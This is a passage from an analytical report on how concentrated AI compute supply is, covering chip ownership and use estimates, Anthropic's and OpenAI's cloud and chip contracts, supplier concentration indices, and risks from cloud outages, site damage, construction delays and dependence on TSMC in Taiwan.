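The map also shows loose clusters. One includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another includes Anthropic and Amazon, although 55 per cent of all links run between clusters. Some ties last, such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, which documents show in all 48 months. Others are circular. For example, Oracle invested in the model developer Cohere and also sells it cloud capacity, while AMD sells accelerators to Oracle and works with Cohere to run Cohere's models on AMD chips.

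Compute and hardware is the most concentrated part of the map, with an HHI of 540 on the usual scale, against 200 for the whole map. These numbers are far below Akimitsu's because Cen and colleagues count relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a ten-year supply contract. They expect that revenue data would show more concentration. The map is better for finding relationships than for judging how hard a supplier would be to replace. In the compute part, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster and TSMC has 27, but Nvidia could lose most of its partners more easily than it could lose TSMC.

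The paper's coverage is also uneven, since it relies on English-language documents and leaves out private deals. It concludes that concentration is rising, because the most connected organisations account for a growing share of links. But it also reports that the effective number of organisations has trended upwards, which suggests that concentration is falling. The safest reading is that the network has grown quickly and its largest members have grown with it.

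### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data are more useful to a compute buyer than cloud revenue figures because they count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The series ends in 2025 because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not final when Epoch AI did the analysis.

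Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from company revenue and average prices. Dividing Nvidia's sales among buyers is harder. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud companies, a group that seems to exclude Meta, accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combines this with analysts' estimates and arrives at shares of about 21 per cent for Microsoft, 13 for Meta, 9 each for Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 for Oracle. It checks these shares against the companies' capital spending, then raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent because large buyers probably pay less per chip. It then runs simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range for each owner.

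The estimate is good enough to identify the large owners, but differences of a few percentage points mean little. Epoch AI first put the five's share at about two-thirds. It later corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 5 per cent, and that correction alone would raise the share to 70 per cent. The split of AMD's chips relies heavily on one research firm's figures for 2024. The number of chips smuggled into China is even less certain, at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents over two years.

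Google owns the most AI compute only because it designs its own chips. At the end of 2025 it had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) to Google's own TPUs. Google's Nvidia chips amounted to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Meta's 1.8 million.

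According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second. TPUs may not be gaining on Nvidia, though, because the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. If that trend held from the end of 2025, sales reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, and TPUs made up about 22 per cent of them, the same share as in Voronoi's figures three quarters earlier.

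Google will not own all the new TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026.

Epoch AI doesn't publish an HHI for owners, but its estimates imply one between roughly 1,200 and 1,600, depending on how much of the 71 per cent Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle each own. This is close to Akimitsu's figure for cloud and below the American threshold of 1,800. Developers have a narrower choice, though, because owners keep much of their compute for themselves. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025. Google assigned about half of its AI compute to its cloud division, which also uses some of it to run Google's own models for business customers.

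### Who uses them

The compute a developer owns differs most from the compute it uses when it rents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had available for research, training and serving customers, counting compute they owned, rented or got from a parent company.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
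|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The main uncertainty for Google DeepMind is its share of Google's compute, which could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so it is unclear whether OpenAI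 or Google DeepMind had more.

Turning these figures into shares of world compute requires an estimate of how many chips were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or in storage. About 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent and the five developers' combined share at probably less than half. The later estimates in the table are consistent with this, adding up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million. With slower installation the combined share could be close to half, although the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta would then be lower too.

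The rest goes to many other uses, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, image and video generators, and smaller developers' language models. In principle, OpenAI and Anthropic could outbid some of these users, so they have more room to grow than new chips alone would allow.

That room may not last long. Epoch AI puts the two companies' combined share at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at 20 per cent and both rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year instead, in line with the more recent sales trend, the two would reach 80 per cent in about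 three years rather than five.

Before then, their growth would have to slow towards that of the chip industry, or the industry would have to speed up. Computing power is getting cheaper, but Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would still require annual spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

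## How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute contracts

The public knows much more about Anthropic's compute contracts than about OpenAI's. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and listed its shares on 19 November. OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially and then postponed it, so what is known of its contract terms comes from announcements, suppliers' filings and the press.

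### Anthropic's suppliers and terms

All the terms in this table come from Anthropic's filings. Tom's Hardware compiled most of them from the first public version. The newer figures for Google and Microsoft, and the change in Lambda's terms, come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, which compares that version with the 10 November amendment.

| Supplier | Chips | Sum ($ billion) | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
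|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | about 161.2 in rent | five-year leases, the first from 2026 | only on a default |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
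| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least 47.2, up to 49.2 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | for breach, or for any tranche Microsoft has not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to 44.6 | into 2033 | for breach, late delivery or poor availability |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about 41.3 | into 2034 | either side can now end 34.9 of it; the rest for breach or missed milestones |
| AMD | AMD | expected to exceed 20, not fixed | from 2027 | only for AMD's breach |
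| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | estimated at 125 to 150 | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | not stated |

Anthropic spread its contracts this widely partly because it had to. It told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus. Demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork also surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

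The split between suppliers looks more like the result of buying from the cheapest first, up to its capacity, than of deliberately capping each supplier's share. When its long contracts fell short of demand, Anthropic bought compute at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Short-term compute made up about half of the third quarter's compute bill of $9.9 billion. Compute spending rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, although $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme also contributed.

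Anthropic's prospectus gives no gigawatt figures, so the capacity estimates here come from announcements and the trade press. InterCapital lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Google and Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. Converge Digest lists up to about 1 gigawatt from Microsoft. Lambda's main site, in Texas, is planned to have roughly 350 megawatts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026).

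Dividing the sums by these capacities gives $22 billion per gigawatt for Amazon and $100 billion for Lambda. Most of that gap is probably an artefact, because Amazon's $110 billion is a minimum and its 5 gigawatts is a maximum, so the sum need not pay for all of the capacity.

### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November, press reports gave totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Some of the growth came from new contracts, but much of the difference arises because the totals include different commitments.

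| Date (2026) | Total ($ billion) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 518 | six partners, from a confidential draft |
| October | over 600 | a later draft, with Nscale and Lambda added |
| 26 October | at least 475 | six cloud contracts, without chip leases |
| 26 October | 782–807 | every row of the supplier table, at that date's sums |
| 2 November | 320.0 | the prospectus's table of contractual obligations |
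| 2 November | 895.4 | all purchase commitments and leases, including later signings |
| 10 November | 900.9 | the same, updated |

Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down the total into $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 80 per cent of that, which matches the firm share Reuters reported.

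By 26 October, SpaceXAI's maximum had risen by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion. Nscale and Lambda added $85.9 billion, bringing the total to $657 billion. Tom's Hardware calculated a total of $782–807 billion by including the estimate for TPUs delivered from 2028.

Kahn's $475 billion figure leaves out Broadcom and AMD. Kahn calls it a minimum, but it counts the SpaceXAI and Nscale contracts at their maximum value, so the firm commitments totaled less.

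The amendment of 2 November gave Anthropic's own totals for the first time. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the table of obligations comes to $320.0 billion, nearly all of it purchase commitments, and is part of the $895.4 billion total. The larger figure also includes leases that had not started and contracts signed after September. The first eight rows of the supplier table came to about $664 billion at that date, so at least $230 billion must be for something else.

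Buildings and power probably account for much of the remainder. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that at the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, twice Broadcom's rent. Some power and data-centre agreements last 20 years. The supplier contracts with known end dates all finish by 2036, but Anthropic's commitments run to 2045.

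The total rose by $5.5 billion to $900.9 billion on 10 November, and the larger Microsoft contract explains $2.3–4.3 billion of the increase. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that Anthropic expects to spend another $150–175 billion under arrangements without fixed sums. If all of that spending went ahead, the total would exceed $1 trillion.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this total, about 8 per cent, falls due in the year to September 2027. Mint reports that about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030.

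Anthropic may never have to pay $213.8 billion, or 24 per cent, of the total. Its amendment of 2 November lists this amount under arrangements that a party could already terminate or that depended on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, a site or a permit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic expects to pay all but $4.3 billion of this after September 2027.

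### Who bears the risk

Minimum-spend commitments, such as those to Amazon and Google, leave the buyer with the risk that demand falls short. They also weaken Anthropic's bargaining position, because it can credibly threaten to move only the spending above the minimum.

Anthropic's own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, a tenth of the minimum it must spend with Amazon alone. He also reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spends.

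Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), about twice the payments due over the following year. The share sale then raised about $79 billion before fees, based on the price and number of shares given in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A collapse in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic before its suppliers, though a supplier with a ten-year contract is still relying on a company whose revenue was $41 million in 2023.

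Sean stresses that a minimum becomes revenue only as the cloud company builds, powers and hands over each block of capacity. Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can also cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

Nscale bears much more risk than Microsoft because it has to spend money it has not yet raised. Its contract with Anthropic covers four tranches at one campus, and Anthropic starts paying for each only after accepting it. If a tranche is late enough, Anthropic can drop it and owe nothing further for it. An industry-wide chip shortage can excuse a delay, but only if Nscale placed binding orders within a set period, so it has placed equipment orders that it can no longer cancel. Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*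 reports these terms from Nscale's prospectus. Nscale expects to spend $21–22 billion on computing equipment and $10–10.5 billion on the first building. On 12 November, it had no binding commitments for the financing that the Anthropic contracts require.

Lambda missed the deadline to secure the lease on a site, which gave both Lambda and Anthropic the right to end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion contract. TNOnline reports that neither had given notice by 10 November and that Anthropic said it did not currently intend to. Anthropic can wait to see whether Lambda finds a site, and could use its termination right to ask for better terms. But Lambda could also end that part of the contract if another customer offered more.

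A ceiling such as SpaceXAI's "up to $120.5 billion" is much more than the buyer is committed to pay. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which SpaceXAI expects to do in December 2026. The fixed periods of the two main agreements end in January and March 2027, and either side can then cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the first could end by early April and the second by the end of May. Even at the full rate for all six months from December to May, Anthropic would pay less than $19 billion.

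SpaceXAI has cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour per chip to $10–12, and Anthropic has declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. At the $5 an hour that SpaceXAI is now asking for the H200s, they would cost about $180 million a month, or 6 per cent of the full monthly bill, so Anthropic has given up only a small part of what it rents. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects Anthropic to keep renting and says it may want another 10 gigawatts.

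However, SpaceXAI can cancel too, and Cape Fear Advisors note that it could do so months before most of the conditional capacity arrives. If smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda lost access to credit, Anthropic would need SpaceXAI for longer, which would give SpaceXAI more bargaining power.

Broadcom's leases are the least flexible. Neither side can cancel except on a default, and Anthropic pays rent for five years on chips that newer ones may surpass in two. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* cites a specialist at the rating agency KBRA who considers TPUs harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies use them. A supplier that can find another tenant has less need for a strict contract, which may be one reason why Anthropic's easiest exits are all from Nvidia capacity.

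Power contracts can outlast several generations of chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and uncapped fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. A gas plant built for one data centre may have no other buyer, so the plant's lenders rely entirely on the developer's promise to pay.

### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI signed its best-known compute contracts in 2025 and early 2026. This table shows the figures at signing, and OpenAI and its suppliers may have changed some of them since.

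| Supplier | Sum or capacity | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | over $300 billion, 4.5 gigawatts | about five years | announced; start in 2027 only reported |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not published | announced |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | seven and eight years | announced |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion in three contracts | first contract to 2030 | in CoreWeave's filings and announcements |
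| Cerebras | 750 megawatts, more than $10 billion | to 2028 | capacity announced; sum reported |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | from late 2026 | in AMD's filings; no price |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | late 2026 to 2029 | announced; no price |
| Nvidia | at least 10 gigawatts of systems | from late 2026 | letter of intent |
| Google | not published | not published | cloud contract confirmed; chip purchase only reported |

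Microsoft had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute until October 2025, when it gave it up in the agreement that included the $250 billion purchase. OpenAI announced its first contract with Amazon less than a week later. Microsoft is still heavily exposed to OpenAI. In January 2026 it told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts, or roughly $280 billion. Anthropic's minimum is a smaller share of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, about 19 per cent by Sean's calculation.

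Some of the commitments are much firmer than others. A letter of intent, such as OpenAI's with Nvidia, records a plan but usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy. Nvidia warned investors in November 2025 that a final agreement might not follow, and in February 2026 OpenAI described a smaller plan for 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's next systems. The contracts with AMD and Broadcom specify gigawatts but no price, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would owe if it took less. OpenAI has published almost no exit terms for its contracts.

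Google's role as a supplier to OpenAI is the least certain. In mid-2025, OpenAI confirmed that it used Google's cloud but said it was only testing TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale. The press has since reported that OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips. A purchase on any scale would give OpenAI a source of accelerators independent of Nvidia, though still dependent on the same factories in Taiwan.

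Adding up OpenAI's announcements would count some capacity twice. OpenAI runs Nvidia's systems in Microsoft's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's data centres, so a gigawatt of Nvidia systems and a gigawatt of Oracle capacity may be the same gigawatt. The Oracle contract also overlaps with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan. Reuters expects OpenAI to share Stargate's costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

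OpenAI's own totals have also varied. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the lower one may not reflect a cut, but neither is an audited list of obligations of the kind a publicly traded company must publish.

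### How concentrated each developer's contracts are

A buyer's HHI can be estimated by using each supplier's stated sum to calculate its share of the developer's purchases. The sums for Anthropic's eight named suppliers total $666 billion, using Microsoft's minimum and leaving out the estimate for TPUs after 2028. Broadcom has 24 per cent of this total, Google and SpaceXAI 18 each, Amazon 17, and the others 7 or less each, so the HHI is about 1,660. Only five of OpenAI's suppliers have stated sums. Oracle has 42 per cent of their total and Microsoft 35, and the HHI is about 3,320.

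| Basis | HHI | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, eight suppliers, stated sums | 1,660 | 6.0 |
| Anthropic, only Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, five largest contracts, yearly rate | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, by chip family | 3,530 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, five suppliers, stated sums | 3,320 | 3.0 |

OpenAI's contracts are probably more concentrated than Anthropic's, but these numbers aren't enough to tell by how much. OpenAI's deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Google have no stated price, so they count as zero in its figure, even though it has announced 26 gigawatts of chips with three of those companies. Including a price for those chip plans would lower OpenAI's HHI if they add capacity, but would make the HHI meaningless if they duplicate capacity that Oracle and Microsoft already provide.

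Counting some contracts at their maximum value distorts Anthropic's HHI. The calculation includes $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, but Anthropic is firmly committed to less than a sixth of that. The HHI rises to 2,850 without SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda and AMD, whose contract amounts are maximums, conditional or not fixed.

Differences in contract length matter just as much. Amazon's $110 billion covers ten years, or $11 billion a year, while SpaceXAI's full rate is $37 billion a year. By yearly rate, SpaceXAI accounts for 36 per cent of Anthropic's five largest contracts, the largest share, ahead of Broadcom with 31 per cent. These shares assume that Anthropic pays the other four suppliers at an even rate, but its payments grow as suppliers deliver.

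Actual spending in the third quarter was even more concentrated. SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion, 34.5 per cent of its revenue, from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. If so, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter, and the HHI of that spending was at least 2,600 whatever the other shares were. Anthropic's long contracts will spread its purchases more widely once the capacity comes online, but in late 2026 it depended heavily on the one supplier that would soon be able to end its contract on 90 days' notice.

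The HHI by chip family is higher because several suppliers sell the same chips. TPUs account for $282 billion of Anthropic's total and Nvidia's chips for $254 billion. These figures count all of Amazon's contract as Trainium, which the prospectus doesn't confirm. A flaw in TPUs or in their supply would affect two large contracts.

Anthropic is also splitting single contracts into separate ones, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases a building early, hires a company to run it, and leases the chips later, when it knows which it wants. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such site opened in 2026. This approach spreads the spending across more companies, which lowers the HHI, but the site cannot operate without all of them. If a landlord, a power supplier and a chip lessor each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about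 14 per cent.

### Running four kinds of chip as one pool

Having several suppliers helps in an emergency only if the developer can move work between them. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. It does not disclose how it divides that compute between training, research and customers. Anthropic says that using several kinds of chip lets it run each job on the chips that suit it best. When one kind is fully in use, a job can go to the next best, so spare capacity anywhere in the pool has some value.

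Anthropic's pool of chips requires engineering that most companies never do. Developers usually program accelerators through the chip maker's software, but Anthropic works closer to the hardware. Co-founder Tom Brown told Semafor in March 2025 that the company had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer the instruction set of Nvidia's chips. The instruction set is the lowest level of software control, and Nvidia tries to hide it from competitors. Amazon agreed to open up the instruction set of its Trainium2 chip, which Brown named as a key benefit of switching to it.

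Each kind of chip also has its own faults. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had quality problems that took weeks to trace, and it later published an account of them. In one case, a wrong setting on its TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In another, an error in the software that translates programs for TPUs sometimes made the model miss the most probable next word. These two faults were harder to find because they did not affect requests sent to other chips. A developer that uses four families of chip has to test every change on all of them.

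Serving customers is the easiest work to move. The model runs as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. Once engineers have made it run well on a second kind of chip, the developer can start copies there and redirect requests to them. Losing one site reduces the number of requests the developer can handle, but copies at other sites keep running.

Thousands of chips train a single model together and exchange results after every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs. Engineers divide the model among the chips to suit their memory and the network between them, and a different chip family needs a different division. Different kinds of chips also round numbers slightly differently, which can disrupt a run that moves from one kind to another partway through. A developer can save the model's state and restart on other chips, but it needs a large enough block of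 them in one place and software already tuned for them. It is therefore much easier to put the next training run on different chips than to move the current one.

The value of an exit term therefore depends on whether the contract is for training or serving. Ninety days' notice is probably enough to move copies of a finished model if spare chips are available, but it may be too short for a training run that takes months.

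A smaller buyer could sign with several clouds, but it could not easily copy the pool. Most of the pool's cost is salaries for specialised engineers, and the total salary bill depends more on the number of chip families than on the number of chips. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute, so a 1 per cent saving is worth $390 million. For a company that spends $50 million a year, saving the same percentage is worth $500,000, which might not pay for one engineer.

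Larger customers also get more attention from suppliers. Amazon reports that its chip designers and Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily, and that Anthropic's experience training Claude influences the design of future Trainium chips. The two companies together built a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. A small customer has to accept chips as designed, and is usually better off with one chip family that has good public software, even though it then depends on one designer.

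OpenAI is moving in the same direction as Anthropic, from mostly Nvidia chips to a mix that also includes AMD, Cerebras, Trainium and its own design. It is large enough to pay for the engineering, but it must do much of that work before its newer contracts give it a real alternative to Nvidia.

Both companies have reportedly also shown interest in sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 350 megawatts at Lambda's site in Texas. SpaceXAI's first data centre in Memphis holds over 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws more than 300 megawatts. At that ratio, a small site would hold roughly 15,000 to 22,000 chips, enough to run many copies of a model but too few for the largest training runs. Small sites make sense where a modest grid connection already exists, since a large new one can take years. But matching Lambda's site would take 12 to 18 of them, each with its own lease, power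 supply and security to arrange.

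## Interruptions of compute supply and what a second supplier protects against

A second supplier protects a developer only against events that leave that supplier working. Which events those are depends on the cause.

| Cause | Usual length | When a second supplier helps |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault at a cloud company | hours | if the developer already runs a copy of its service there |
| Damage or loss of power at a site | hours to months | if the other site is outside the affected area |
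| Late construction | months | if the other supplier's capacity is finished |
| Halt in chip production | months to years | hardly at all, unless its chips come from other factories |
| Legal ban | until the law changes or a licence arrives | only if the ban doesn't cover it |

### Software faults at cloud companies

On 20 October 2025, a fault disrupted Amazon's cloud in northern Virginia for about 14 and a half hours. By Amazon's account, it began with the programs that update the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One program ran late and applied an old set of addresses just as another was deleting old sets. This left the database with no address, so other systems could not connect to it. Engineers restored the address within three hours, but the system that starts new virtual servers relied on the same database and had built up a backlog it could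 not clear.

Perplexity, an AI search company, went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed the fault at Amazon. Anthropic's Claude stayed up even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, which CNBC credited to Anthropic's use of several clouds. This is probably the best public example of a second supplier helping an AI developer. However, Amazon's other regions kept working, so a customer with enough servers in one of them, such as Oregon, could also have stayed up without a second supplier.

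Google's outage on 12 June 2025 affected every region, so using a second Google region would not have protected customers. Google had added new code to the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. The code could not handle a blank field. When someone entered a policy containing one, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed. Most regions recovered within about two hours, though some products had problems for more than seven.

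Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, has its own network in hundreds of cities, but Google's outage that day disrupted its services too. One of its basic services stored its central data partly on Google's cloud. Cloudflare had earlier dropped another storage provider while it rebuilt the system, and hadn't yet finished the replacement. The service failed for almost two and a half hours, and every request to Cloudflare's own AI models failed with it.

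On 18 November 2025, a Cloudflare outage prevented many users from reaching ChatGPT or Claude for around three hours. A database change had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated traffic. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it, and Cloudflare took nearly six hours to recover fully. OpenAI and Anthropic had little wrong with their compute, but both used Cloudflare to connect users to it, so someone who paid for both products as insurance could still have lost access to both.

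These cases suggest that a second cloud protects well against software faults if the developer has moved everything essential to it, including logins, stored data and the route by which users connect. A developer can test this by deliberately switching off one supplier, but few publish the results.

### Damage, lost power and late construction

Cloud companies divide each region into zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire in one zone doesn't stop the others. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two of Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in the Emirates were out of service at the same time. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

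A second cloud company in the Gulf would have faced the same drones, while an Amazon data centre in Europe did not. Distance between sites protects against physical damage more than the number of suppliers does. Two suppliers that share a building or a substation offer even less protection than two in the same region.

A backup protects against an interruption only if it is used. In late November 2025, the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago that hosts the futures exchange CME. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because it expected a quick repair. Trading stopped for more than ten hours. Waiting was reasonable given what CME knew, because switching sites carries its own risks. An AI developer would face a similar choice if its compute supply failed halfway through a training run.

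Anthropic's prospectus says that most of its data centres are in the United States and that its remaining infrastructure may not readily take over if it lost a major facility, according to *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險 從台積電供應到AI威脅人類生存*, a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of how likely an event is. But this warning fits the engineering, since copies of a finished model are much easier to move than a training run.

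Local opposition is another risk that American sites share. Anthropic says that opponents of data centres now coordinate across jurisdictions and that its prominence may draw attention to projects linked to it. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company is expanding abroad partly to reduce its exposure to moratoriums, new regulation and power failures in the United States. Two suppliers in different countries would protect it better against these risks than five American ones.

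Delays in opening data centres are a more common problem than fires. In September 2026, Oracle cited force majeure, a contract term for events outside a party's control, over a New Mexico campus meant to provide compute for OpenAI. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, attributes this to environmental groups' opposition and regulatory setbacks, which had complicated Oracle's efforts to secure power. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside company was late with a data centre.

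A second supplier helps with a delay only if its capacity is ready, and the causes of delay tend to affect the whole industry. According to UA.News, Anthropic attributes slow power connections partly to permits, legal challenges and supply-chain disruption. If two suppliers are waiting for a utility to build the same transmission line, both will be late. Suppliers that are short of finance can also fail to build on time, even if permits arrive quickly.

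If a force majeure clause applies, the supplier usually owes no damages for the delay, so the buyer loses the capacity and gets no compensation to spend on a replacement. The right to drop late capacity, which Anthropic has with Nscale and Microsoft, saves the buyer money but doesn't replace the missing chips.

### Taiwan as a common cause

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several suppliers because they share a dependency. Chip production in Taiwan is the clearest example for AI compute. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google all design accelerators but depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣！警告台積電供應風險 自爆曾受影響*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Huawei is the main exception, because American export controls cut it off from TSMC.

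For Anthropic, this cancels most of the apparent benefit of diversification. The HHI of its contracts is about 1,660 by supplier and 3,530 by chip family, but it would be close to 10,000 by the company that makes the processors. In the formula for joint failure, ρ is near 1 for this hazard, even if the suppliers' software faults are almost independent.

In its prospectus, Anthropic lists military conflict, blockade, trade restrictions and natural disaster among the events that could severely disrupt chip supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. Anthropic adds that efforts to build capacity outside Taiwan, including in the United States, "may not produce adequate compute to materially reduce these concentration risks" in the foreseeable future. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, but most of its operations and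 suppliers remain in Taiwan.

These hazards differ greatly in how long they would last. After the strong earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its factory equipment running again within ten hours. A blockade or a war could stop exports for months, and Anthropic warns that the effects could last years, because replacement factories take that long to build and qualify. No such event is on record, so its probability cannot be estimated from past cases.

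If chip production halted, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and buyers could still install others they had already bought. If production had stopped at the end of 2025, installing those chips could have increased the installed total by 25 to 67 per cent.

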